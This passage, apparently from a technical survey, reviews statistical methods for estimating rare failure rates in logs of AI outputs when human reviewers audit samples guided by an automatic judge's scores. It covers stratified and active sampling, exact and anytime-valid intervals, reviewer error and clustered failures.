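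Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, combined allocation with correction. They divide the outputs into strata by the judge's score, apply PPI++ within each stratum with its own λₖ, and add up the results weighted by each stratum's share Wₖ. The best number of reviews in stratum k is

nₖ proportional to Wₖ · σₖ

where σₖ is the standard deviation of y − λₖ · m. This is Neyman's rule applied to what the correction leaves over. Nobody knows σₖ beforehand, so they guess it from the judge's confidence. For a judge that gives each output a probability of failure mᵢ, and with λₖ at 1, the guess for σₖ² is the average of mᵢ(1 − mᵢ) in the stratum.

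They tried this on document summaries, answers with cited evidence, and photographs of galaxies. For the summaries, 300 human ratings gave about as narrow an interval as 600 ratings without a judge. The intervals were also narrower than those of PPI++ without strata. But the comparison didn't include the oldest alternative, using the scores only to form strata and then averaging the human ratings.

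Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, dropped strata and gave every output its own probability of review:

πᵢ = (n/N) · uᵢ/ū

Here n is the intended number of reviews, uᵢ measures the model's uncertainty about output i, and ū is the average uncertainty. The estimate comes from the augmented estimator of earlier decades, which divides each reviewed output's prediction error by πᵢ. In some experiments, active inference needed over 80% fewer labels than classical methods.

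For a yes-or-no outcome, Zrnic and Candès set uᵢ to 2 · min(mᵢ, 1 − mᵢ). When failures are rare, this is twice the predicted risk. Auditing in proportion to risk would again give a standard error of 0.062 points in the running example, the same as with no judge. The square-root rule, which gives the 1,400 and 3,600 above, is much better. The two rules differ less for common outcomes, such as whether people approve of a president, one of their test cases.

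### When confident scores hide failures

Under all these rules, reviewers check few of the outputs on which the judge is confident. If that confidence is misplaced, the audit will miss failures among those outputs, and its results may not show that it missed them.

Suppose the judge is right about the near-threshold outputs but gives each of the other 931,000 a one-in-a-million chance of failure, when the true chance is about one in 1,900. Using the judge's figures, Neyman's rule assigns 4,500 audits to the near-threshold group and 500 to the rest. The estimate is still unbiased, but its standard error rises to 0.096 points, much larger than without a judge.

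The typical audit of this kind gives a misleadingly precise estimate. In about 77% of such audits, the 500 reviews find no failures, and the estimate is about 0.747% with a calculated standard error of 0.012 percentage points. The true rate of 0.796% is four standard errors higher. In the remaining audits, each failure among the 500 represents more than 1,800 outputs and raises the estimate by 0.19 percentage points.

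Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, ran into the problem with survey data on approval of a presidential candidate. They deliberately trained the predictive model on little data, so that it judged its own uncertainty badly, and active sampling then did worse than uniform sampling. Their remedy is to mix the two. In the simplest version, if aᵢ is the probability that the score suggests, output i gets

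πᵢ = (1 − r) · aᵢ + r · n/N

with r between 0 and 1. This sets a *minimum sampling rate*, because no output's chance of review can fall below r · n/N, however confident the judge is. The variance can then be at most about 1/r times what equal chances would give. With r at one half, the standard error can be at most about 41% higher than in an equal-chance audit.

For the running example, the possible divisions of 5,000 audits compare as follows:

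| How the operator uses the score | Near-threshold outputs read | Other unflagged outputs read | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 250 | 4,750 | 0.062 |
| As a correction only | 250 | 4,750 | 0.061 |
| To allocate, with accurate scores | 1,410 | 3,590 | 0.042 |
| Half of the audits at equal chance, half by accurate scores | 830 | 4,170 | 0.044 |
| To allocate, with overconfident scores | 4,500 | 500 | 0.096 |
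| Half of the audits at equal chance, half by overconfident scores | 2,370 | 2,630 | 0.045 |

The insurance is cheap. Mixing costs 0.002 points if the scores are accurate and saves 0.051 if they are overconfident.

Li and colleagues choose r from data by estimating how large the prediction errors are for different kinds of items, then finding the r that would give the smallest variance. Because that estimate may be wrong too, they look for the r that gives the smallest variance under the worst errors within a set distance of the estimate. They prove that in large samples the mixture is no worse than either pure method if the chosen r approaches the best one. An operator with ten audited failures cannot estimate much about where the judge goes wrong, and is probably better off fixing r at about one half before the audit starts.

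### Keeping the number of reviews fixed

Active inference uses a separate weighted coin toss to decide whether to review each output, so the number of reviews varies. This is awkward for anyone with a fixed budget and can make the estimate less accurate. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (Skalnes and Oberst, 2026) instead uses conditional Poisson sampling, a method from the 1960s. The computer first adjusts the odds of each toss so that every output will have its intended probability of review, πᵢ. Then, in principle, it repeats the whole set of tosses until exactly n outputs are selected.

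They prove that, in large samples, fixing the number of reviews never gives a higher variance than separate coin tosses. The two differ most when the predictions are biased. If the judge overstates the failure rate, each extra review adds a negative error on average, so the estimate falls as the sample grows. If the judge gives every unflagged output a 10% chance of failure, coin tosses with equal probability and an untuned correction give a standard error of 0.15 percentage points. Reviewing exactly 5,000 outputs reduces it to 0.062 points, because the constant prediction cancels.

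But a fixed number of reviews doesn't protect against bad selection probabilities. In one experiment, Skalnes and Oberst distorted a model until it predicted 65% approval of Trump in a survey where the true figure was 30%, and used the same model to choose whom to sample. Their method had a typical error 13% lower than the coin tosses but 86% higher than simple random sampling. For very biased predictors, they recommend simple random sampling or a different model for choosing the sample.

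### Learning the allocation from the reviews

Instead of trusting the judge's confidence, an operator can measure how much the outcomes vary. Yu, Zhai and Sra (2019), in *Near Optimal Stratified Sampling*, treated this as a problem of exploration. One more review in stratum h lowers the variance of the estimate by

Wₕ²Sₕ² / (nₕ(nₕ + 1))

An operator who knew every Sₕ could divide the reviews optimally by giving each one in turn to the stratum with the largest value. Yu and colleagues offered two methods that don't require this knowledge. Explore-then-commit divides some of the reviews equally among the strata, estimates each Sₕ² and then follows the rule. The upper confidence bound method updates the estimates after each review and adds a bonus of c · √(log n/nₕ) to each Sₕ², which treats a stratum with few reviews as more variable than estimated. They proved that under both methods, the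 extra variance from not knowing the Sₕ shrinks roughly as the inverse square of the number of reviews, much faster than the variance itself.

That guarantee applies to large samples. When failures are rare, even a big pilot can go wrong the way Neyman's small ones would. If the operator first audits 500 outputs from each of the two groups, there is a 77% chance that the 500 low-scoring outputs contain no failures. If there are none, the rule assigns all 4,000 remaining audits to the near-threshold group, which is the same division the overconfident judge produced.

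Pooling the pilot with the later reviews would also bias the estimate. If the pilot finds no failures in the low-scoring group, that group gets no further review and its estimated rate stays at zero. If the pilot happens to find one, thousands more reviews follow, and pooling them with the pilot lowers the estimated rate. On average, the pooled estimate would include only about a third of the 490 failures in that group.

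Upper confidence bounds avoid this problem but make the estimate less precise. With c set to 1, the bonus is much larger than the true variances, so the method samples groups more nearly in proportion to their sizes. It would audit about 460 near-threshold outputs instead of 1,400, giving a standard error of roughly 0.050 points. Anyone who stops sampling when the estimate looks settled needs confidence intervals that remain valid when checked repeatedly.

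*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) uses upper confidence bounds to divide human labels among many estimates, each made with PPI++. In a simulation, the method matched the accuracy of equal allocation with up to 22.7% fewer human labels. In a real survey with 68 questions and over 2,000 respondents, the reduction was at most 4.5%. The method helps most when the questions differ greatly in difficulty, cost or importance.

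### Which of these steps pays for itself

Most of these studies compared a new method with one that made less use of the scores. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (October 2026), Liu, Zou and colleagues asked what each step adds for someone who already sorts outputs into strata by score. Their baseline needs no pilot or correction. It divides the outputs into ten such strata, samples each in proportion to its size and takes the weighted average of the human labels.

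They used four collections with complete human labels, hid the labels, and revealed only those that a method asked for:

| Collection | Items | What people judged | Source of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 648 | Which of two responses is better | Mistral and Qwen models |
| Chatbot Arena | 2,870 | Which of two responses is better | Mistral and Qwen models |
| HelpSteer3 | 2,017 | Which of two responses is better | Mistral and Qwen models |
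| AttributedQA | 1,000 for each of 19 systems | Whether the cited evidence supports the answer | AutoAIS, an automatic checker |

In the main comparisons, each method was limited to labels for a quarter of the items. Without score strata, the mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher on the three preference collections and more than twice as high for some of the AttributedQA systems.

Adding a correction to the ten strata reduced the error only slightly. Liu and colleagues calculated the best possible linear correction from the complete set of labels, which no real evaluator has, and it lowered the mean squared error by only another 1.00% to 5.27%. Corrections fitted to the sampled labels sometimes increased the error slightly. Without score strata, similar corrections reduced the error by between 4% and 38% on the preference collections. Strata and corrections evidently use much of the same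 information, so adding the second method improves the estimate much less than adding the first.

Unequal allocation had larger effects in both directions. Liu and colleagues guessed the variation in each stratum from the judge's probabilities, much as Fisch and colleagues did. The error fell for 13 of the 19 AttributedQA systems, but the changes ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the best case, the human labels were identical within each of the five lowest strata, so the allocation rule was right to move labels elsewhere. In the worst case, the judge was almost certain that the answers in the top stratum had support, so the rule cut that stratum from 25 labels to 5, but people agreed for only 77% of the answers.

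Sharpening the judges' probabilities raised the error in 26 of 27 configurations. Softening them lowered it in 20, mostly by moving the allocation closer to proportional.

One design in the pilot experiments in effect tested the minimum sampling rate. For each AttributedQA system, it allocated the first 50 of 250 labels to the strata in proportion to size and only the other 200 according to the judge's confidence. The number of systems with a lower error than the baseline rose from 13 to 17. The largest increase in error fell from 72% to 25%, and the largest reduction was still about half.

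Using those first 50 labels to learn a better allocation was less successful. The table compares several ways of dividing the remaining 200 with the design that followed the judge's confidence. All of them pool the pilot labels with the later ones:

| Division of the remaining labels | Systems with a lower error (of 19) | Median change in mean squared error | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
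| By the judge's confidence | (baseline) | (baseline) | 93.75% to 95.08% |
| Learned from the pilot | 0 | +9.6% | 75.24% to 91.22% |
| Average of learned and proportional | 8 | +1.6% | 92.17% to 94.02% |
| Average of learned and confidence-based | 17 | −7.4% | 88.09% to 93.54% |

*Coverage* is the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains the true value. Averaging the learned division with the confidence-based one gave the most accurate estimates, but coverage was only 88% to 94%. On the preference collections, averaging helped in only one of eight configurations. The purely learned division had low coverage partly because pooling biased the estimates by up to 1.83 percentage points, and partly because small samples often made the calculated standard error too small.

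The methods that choose individual items did no better against this baseline. A version of robust active sampling beat its own uniform control for 18 of 19 systems but beat the plain stratified average for only 4. It also used more than the intended 250 labels in about 48% of runs.

More accurate estimates for each system did not always lead to better decisions. With 250 labels per system, confidence-based allocation without the pilot identified the best of the 19 systems in 97.2% of repetitions, compared with 99.1% for proportional sampling.

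### Where to start, and when failures are rare

Liu and colleagues recommend their baseline for teams that have scores but no earlier human labels. They suggest five to ten score strata, or fewer if the budget is small, with the number of reviews in each stratum fixed in advance. Teams with human labels from a similar evaluation can replay that evaluation to see whether a correction or an unequal allocation would have helped.

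This is good advice for the kind of data they studied, in which both outcomes are fairly common. If half of the outputs fail 30% of the time and the other half 60%, the standard deviations are 0.46 and 0.49, so the best allocation is almost proportional. Departing from proportional allocation could improve the estimate only slightly and could make it considerably worse.

Unequal allocation is more useful when failures are rare. In the running example, proportional sampling within score strata would give a standard error of about 0.061 percentage points, when 0.042 is possible. Wei and colleagues similarly needed fewer than half as many labels for toxic comments once they sampled the riskier strata more heavily. An operator with rare failures should accept unequal allocation and protect it with a high minimum sampling rate. For example, the operator could draw 2,500 of the 5,000 audits at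 equal chance from all unflagged outputs and divide the other 2,500 among the strata by the square-root rule, fixing both numbers before anyone reads an output.

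## Uncertainty when the random audit finds few failures, or when reviewers err

The estimate of a rare failure rate is based on only a handful of failures, however the operator divides the audits. The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works well when the number of failures found is large. A count of about ten varies asymmetrically around its average, and the standard error calculated from it is imprecise.

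*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) gives the example of a product with a defect rate of 0.5%. The usual interval contains the true rate 94.5% of the time with a sample of 591 items, but only 79.2% of the time with 592. About 15% of such samples contain exactly one defect, which gives an interval with an upper limit equivalent to 2.958 defects per sample. Adding one item raises the expected number of defects from 2.955 to 2.960, so those intervals no longer contain the true rate. An audit of the running example would have the same problem with a sample of about 1,480 outputs.

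Textbooks often allow the usual interval when the sample is expected to contain at least five or ten events. Brown and colleagues showed that even with ten, coverage in large samples can be as low as 92.6%. In the running example, an audit of 5,000 outputs finds ten failures on average, and the interval has almost exactly this coverage. When the interval misses the true rate, it nearly always makes the system look better than it is. The reviewers find five failures or fewer in about 7% of audits, which puts the whole interval below the true rate, and 19 or more in fewer than 1%, which puts it above.

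### An exact interval from a single count

Reviewers have read every flagged output, so the 6,000 failures there are certain. Only the number of missed failures is unknown, and it has to be estimated from the ten found in the audit. *The use of confidence or fiducial limits* (Clopper and Pearson, 1934) shows how to calculate limits from such a count. If the number of missed failures were at the upper limit, an audit would find ten or fewer only 2.5% of the time. If it were at the lower limit, an audit would find ten or more only 2.5% of the time.

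For ten failures in 5,000 audits, the limits are roughly 940 and 3,600 missed failures. Adding the 6,000 failures found among flagged outputs and dividing by all 1,000,000 outputs gives an overall failure rate between 0.694% and 0.960%. The usual method gives 750 to 3,170 missed failures, or an overall rate between 0.675% and 0.917%.

Clopper and Pearson's limits assume independent draws, as if the same output could be audited twice. For a finite log, the exact calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. Bartroff, Lorden and Wang (2021), in *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes*, give a quick way to calculate such intervals with the smallest possible average size. The difference between the two calculations is negligible when the audit covers 0.5% of the stratum, but it can be large in small strata. If reviewers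 read 5,000 of 6,000 outputs and find no failures, the independent-draws formula allows up to three failures among all 6,000, while the hypergeometric calculation allows at most one.

Exact intervals are wider than they need to be, because their coverage can never fall below 95% and is usually higher. The table compares them with two alternatives that Brown and colleagues recommend for small samples:

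| Interval (95%) | Missed failures, if the audit finds 10 | Missed failures, if the audit finds 0 | Coverage in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 750 to 3,170 | 0 to 0 | 93% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 940 to 3,600 | 0 to 720 | 98% |
| Wilson | 1,060 to 3,600 | 0 to 750 | 96% |
| Jeffreys | 1,010 to 3,480 | 0 to 490 | 94% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, reached a similar view about tests of language models. In their simulations with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the model's true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and consider the exact interval too wide. However, some regulators require exact intervals, according to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013). An operator who must promise that the failure rate is below some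 level should probably use the exact interval too. With ten failures, its upper limit is nearly the same as Wilson's.

### When the audit finds no failures

If a stratum has failure rate p₀, a random audit of n of its outputs finds no failures with probability (1 − p₀)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p₀ gives an upper limit of almost exactly 3/n, known as the *rule of three*. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) traces the rule to the one-sided version of Clopper and Pearson's limit.

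If an audit of 5,000 outputs finds no failures, the upper limit is 0.06% of the unflagged outputs, or about 590 missed failures. The overall rate is then between 0.600% and 0.659%. The limit of 720 in the table is higher because it comes from a two-sided interval, which has only a 2.5% risk of error at each end.

Tuyl and colleagues warn against reading the rule as a forecast that the next sample will contain at most three events. If the true rate were at the limit, another audit of 5,000 would have a 35% chance of finding more than three failures.

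The rule is common in drug safety. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients who took the painkiller. If none had liver problems, the researchers could be 95% confident that the rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases, so they added comparison groups.

### How many audits a target requires

The same mistake is easy to make with an AI log. Suppose the operator wants to show with 95% confidence that the overall failure rate is below 1%. The 6,000 flagged failures leave room for 4,000 missed ones, which is 0.41% of the unflagged outputs. By the rule of three, about 730 audits are enough, provided that none of them is a failure. At the true rate of 0.2%, that happens less than a quarter of the time. Larger audits can reach the same limit with some failures:

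| Most failures the audit may contain | Audits needed | Chance of success at the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 730 | 23% |
| 2 | 1,540 | 41% |
| 5 | 2,570 | 59% |
| 10 | 4,150 | 79% |
| 20 | 7,100 | 95% |

A tighter target requires many more audits. To show that missed failures add less than 0.01 percentage points to the overall rate, the operator needs to audit about 29,400 unflagged outputs and find no failures.

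The operator has to pick a row before starting. Someone who audits 730 outputs, extends the sample to 1,160 after finding one failure, and extends it to 1,540 after finding two gets three chances to succeed. If there were actually 4,000 missed failures, the chance of wrongly declaring success would be about 9% instead of 5%.

### Several sampled strata

When reviewers read only part of the flagged stratum, the failure counts in both strata are uncertain. The simplest way to get an interval for the total is to calculate an exact 97.5% interval for each count, then add the lower limits together and the upper limits together. The chance that either interval misses its true count is at most 5%. *Exact confidence intervals for the average causal effect on a binary outcome* (2015) combines two hypergeometric intervals in this way.

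Suppose reviewers find 3,000 failures in half of the flagged outputs and 30 failures in an audit of 15,000 unflagged outputs. The combined interval for the failure rate is 0.71% to 0.91%. It is about 40% wider than the usual interval for the same data, but narrower than the exact interval from reviewing every flagged output and auditing 5,000 unflagged ones.

The method gives a needlessly high total limit when there are many strata. If the operator divides 5,000 clean audits equally among eight strata of equal size and applies the rule of three to each, the upper limit for each stratum is 588 failures. These limits add up to about 4,700, although applying the rule to the whole audit gives a limit of 588. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also warns that combining such limits makes the result even more pessimistic.

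When the audit finds no failures in any sampled stratum, a better upper limit on the number of missed failures is three times the largest weight, where a weight is the number of outputs each audited output represents. This limit covers the worst case, in which all the missed failures are in the stratum with the lowest sampling rate. If every weight is 196, the limit is again 588. If the weights are 35 near the threshold and 259 elsewhere, it is about 780.

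When weights are large, the audit can therefore miss many failures. In the previous section, the overconfident judge's scores led to only 500 audits of low-scoring outputs, so each audited output stood for 1,862. If those 500 contain no failures, the group could still contain about 5,600 failures, or 0.56% of the whole log, although the calculated standard error was only 0.012 percentage points. A minimum sampling rate of half the equal-chance rate keeps every weight at or below 392.

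### Looking at a growing audit every week

Operators usually add audits and recalculate the interval every week. An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true failure rate when the sample size is chosen in advance. The chance that at least one interval misses it grows with each recalculation. If each week adds the same number of reviews and the counts are large, that chance is about 14% after five weeks, 19% after ten and 32% after fifty. A team that stops as soon as the result looks good will often stop at one of the wrong intervals.

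*Anytime-valid* methods limit the total risk to 5% however often people check the results. They work like a series of bets. To test whether 0.41% of the unflagged outputs are failures, the operator starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.0021 for every acceptable output in the audit and by 0.49 for every failure. If the rate is 0.41%, these multipliers average 1, so the average stake is 1 whenever the operator stops. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 5%, because 20 times that chance cannot exceed the average stake of 1. Once the stake reaches 20, the operator can rule out 0.41% and every higher rate.

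In the running example, the stake reaches 20 after about 1,430 audits if none is a failure, and each failure adds about 340. At the true rate of 0.2%, the operator needs about 4,600 audits on average. The fixed plan of 4,150 audits has a 21% chance of falling short, and the operator cannot then simply keep auditing. With the bets, the operator can check the stake after every audit and continue until it reaches 20, although an unlucky run may take much longer than average.

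The operator tests every possible rate this way and keeps those the bets have not ruled out. The remaining rates form a *confidence sequence*, an interval that is valid at all times. The operator can change the multipliers during the audit, but only before seeing the result they apply to.

Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, applied the idea to 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya whose species labels experts had checked. They used Neyman allocation based on predicted error rates, with a minimum sampling rate. To estimate the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points, their method needed a median of 603 expert reviews, compared with 4,021 for an earlier anytime-valid method and 1,481 for the usual interval from a simple random sample. Bad predictions of where the errors are would require more reviews, but the intervals would still be valid.

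*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for a continuing stream of outputs. Several language models judge each item, and the method then randomly selects items for human review. At first, every item has the same chance of selection. Later, the method uses earlier reviews to estimate which items' human labels are harder to predict, and gives those items a higher chance. It also sets a minimum sampling rate and uses a form of the augmented estimator.

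In tests on three collections with existing human labels, about a fifth of the items could receive a human review. The table shows how many labels it took on average to get an interval ten percentage points wide:

| Collection | What the researchers estimated | True value | New method | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | How often an AI judge agrees with people | about 62% | 870 | 1,100 |
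| AllSides | Average leaning of news articles (0 is left, 1 is right) | 0.52 | 483 | 566 |
| Misinfo | Share of headlines that are misinformation | 55% | 616 | 742 |

More than 95% of the confidence sequences contained the true value at every point in the stream. In a simulation, choosing items for human review by how much the AI judges disagreed did markedly worse than choosing them with equal probability, so disagreement is evidently a poor guide to where human reviews are most useful.

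An interval that remains valid whenever the operator stops sampling is wider than one calculated once at the end. In the same simulation, with a budget of about 2,000 human labels, the anytime-valid interval was 5.4 percentage points wide, compared with 3.4 for the interval calculated once. Narrowing it to 3.4 points would take roughly two and a half times as many labels. An operator who will report only one figure, at a date fixed in advance, should use an ordinary exact interval.

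All the true values in these tests were close to one half, and a ten-point interval is too wide to be useful for a failure rate below 1%. Gao and colleagues also assume that the population doesn't change and that the human labels contain no errors.

### When reviewers fail good outputs

That last assumption matters most when failures are rare. Suppose reviewers correctly recognize every real failure but wrongly fail 0.1% of acceptable outputs. The unflagged stratum contains 978,040 acceptable outputs, so reviewing the whole stratum would produce about 980 false failures in addition to the 1,960 real ones. On average, the audit would contain 15 apparent failures, 5 of them false, and the estimated overall rate would rise from 0.796% to 0.894%.

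Further audits narrow the interval without correcting the estimate. With 20,000 audits, the reviewers would find about 60 apparent failures, and the exact interval would be roughly 2,240 to 3,780 missed failures, which no longer includes the true number.

If reviewers overlook a tenth of all real failures, the estimate falls by a tenth, to 0.716%. Wrongly failing one acceptable output in a thousand distorts the estimate more. Among flagged outputs, however, that rate of false failures would add only 14 failures to the 6,000.

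Medicine has more extreme examples. *The First Positive* (2022) considers a test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. Everyone who tests positive has the condition if the test gives no false positives, but only 4.9% of them do if one healthy person in 13,000 tests positive. Surveys have the same problem. StatsChat's *Difficulties in interpreting rare responses in surveys* (2013) discusses an American study in which 45 of the 5,340 women who reported a pregnancy, or 0.8%, also reported being virgins at the time, probably because a few women answered incorrectly.

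Reviewers of AI outputs are unlikely to be right 99.9% of the time on difficult questions. Sanderson, Scholer and Turpin, in *Relatively Relevant*, note that people who judge whether documents are relevant to a search disagree with one another and can be inconsistent in their own judgments. Lin and colleagues cite an estimate that 3.3% of the labels in widely used machine-learning benchmarks are wrong. If reviewers failed acceptable outputs at that rate, an audit of 5,000 outputs with 10 real failures would also produce about 165 false ones.

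An operator who knew the false-failure rate could correct for it with the Rogan–Gladen formula, treating the reviewer as the fallible test. But such a small rate is hard to measure. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to judge 3,000 acceptable outputs without a mistake to show that their rate is below 0.1%.

### Checking the reviewers

Rechecking the apparent failures takes much less work, because the audit contains only about 15 of them and a more expert reviewer can spend an hour on each. If the second reviewer clears nine tenths of the false ones, the number of false failures in the estimate falls from 980 to about 100.

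The second reviewer shouldn't know what the first one decided. Someone who receives only "failures" may expect to find failures, so the operator should mix in some outputs that the first reviewer passed. Even then, a second review helps only if the two reviewers make different mistakes. If the instructions are ambiguous, both may mark the same acceptable output as a failure.

Requiring two people to agree on every failure also removes some real ones. If each reviewer overlooks 10% of real failures, both will recognize only 81% of them, and the estimate of missed failures falls from 1,960 to about 1,590. A third reviewer can settle the few disagreements.

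Passes need checking too, because reviewing the failures again can't reveal any that the first reviewer passed. Reviewing all the audited failures again and a random share of the passes repeats the original design, with the first reviewer as the detector, and has the same weakness. If reviewers miss a tenth of real failures, the nearly 5,000 passes in the audit contain about one missed failure. A random check of 500 passes has only a 10% chance of including it. If the check does include it, it counts as 1,960 failures in the estimate.

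The flagged stratum is a better place to measure how often reviewers overlook failures. If they missed a tenth of the 6,000 failures there, about 4% of the outputs they passed would be failures, and rechecking 500 of those outputs would find about 20. The operator can also hide known failures among the audits. If reviewers recognize 90 of 100, the exact interval for their success rate is 82% to 95%. Both methods assume that reviewers do equally well on failures the detector missed, which may be subtler and harder for people to notice too.

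Sometimes no reviewer is reliable enough to determine whether an output failed. Salim and Welsh (2009), in *Designing 2-phase prevalence studies in the absence of a "gold standard" test*, considered this problem for psychiatric disorders, where even the best diagnosis can be wrong. They treat the truth as unobserved and estimate it from the pattern of agreement among several tests, allowing for tests that tend to make the same mistakes. They stress the importance of collecting data on people who screened negative. This approach requires many cases, and ten audited failures are far too few.

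### Failures that come in clusters

One bug or one user can produce hundreds of related failures. This does not affect the intervals for a fixed log if the operator draws each output separately at random, because every set of 5,000 outputs is then equally likely to be drawn.

Neyman's warning against large units applies if the operator samples whole conversations instead of individual outputs. Suppose the audit covers 500 conversations of ten outputs each, and in each conversation either every output fails or none does. Ten failures in the audit then come from a single conversation. The exact interval for one event in 500 is about 50 to 10,900 missed failures, compared with 940 to 3,600 for ten failures among 5,000 outputs drawn separately. If the audit finds no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 5,900 missed failures instead of 590.

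Real clusters are rarely that uniform. The usual correction is a clustered standard error, which adds to the variance a term for every pair of outputs in the same cluster, based on the product of their deviations from the mean. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that its intervals were still too narrow in small samples. When only a few conversations contain failures, it is safer to count failed conversations instead of failed outputs, or to sample only one output from each conversation. If the operator can identify the clusters before sampling, they can also serve as strata. Mistakes in the Kenyan wildlife records were strongly clustered by camera station, so Lin and colleagues divided the records by station as well as by species.

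Clustered failures also make conclusions about the process behind the log less certain, however the operator draws the sample. If the 1,960 missed failures arose independently, their number would vary from one log to the next with a standard deviation of about 44, or 0.004 percentage points. If they came from 20 separate incidents with 98 failures each, and the number of incidents varied by chance, the standard deviation would be about 440, or 0.044 points. This is about 70% of the audit's standard error of 0.062 points, and reviewing more of the same log cannot reduce it. Reviewers can look for clusters by tracing each audited failure to its cause. Ten failures are much weaker evidence about next month if they came from only two causes than if each had a different cause.
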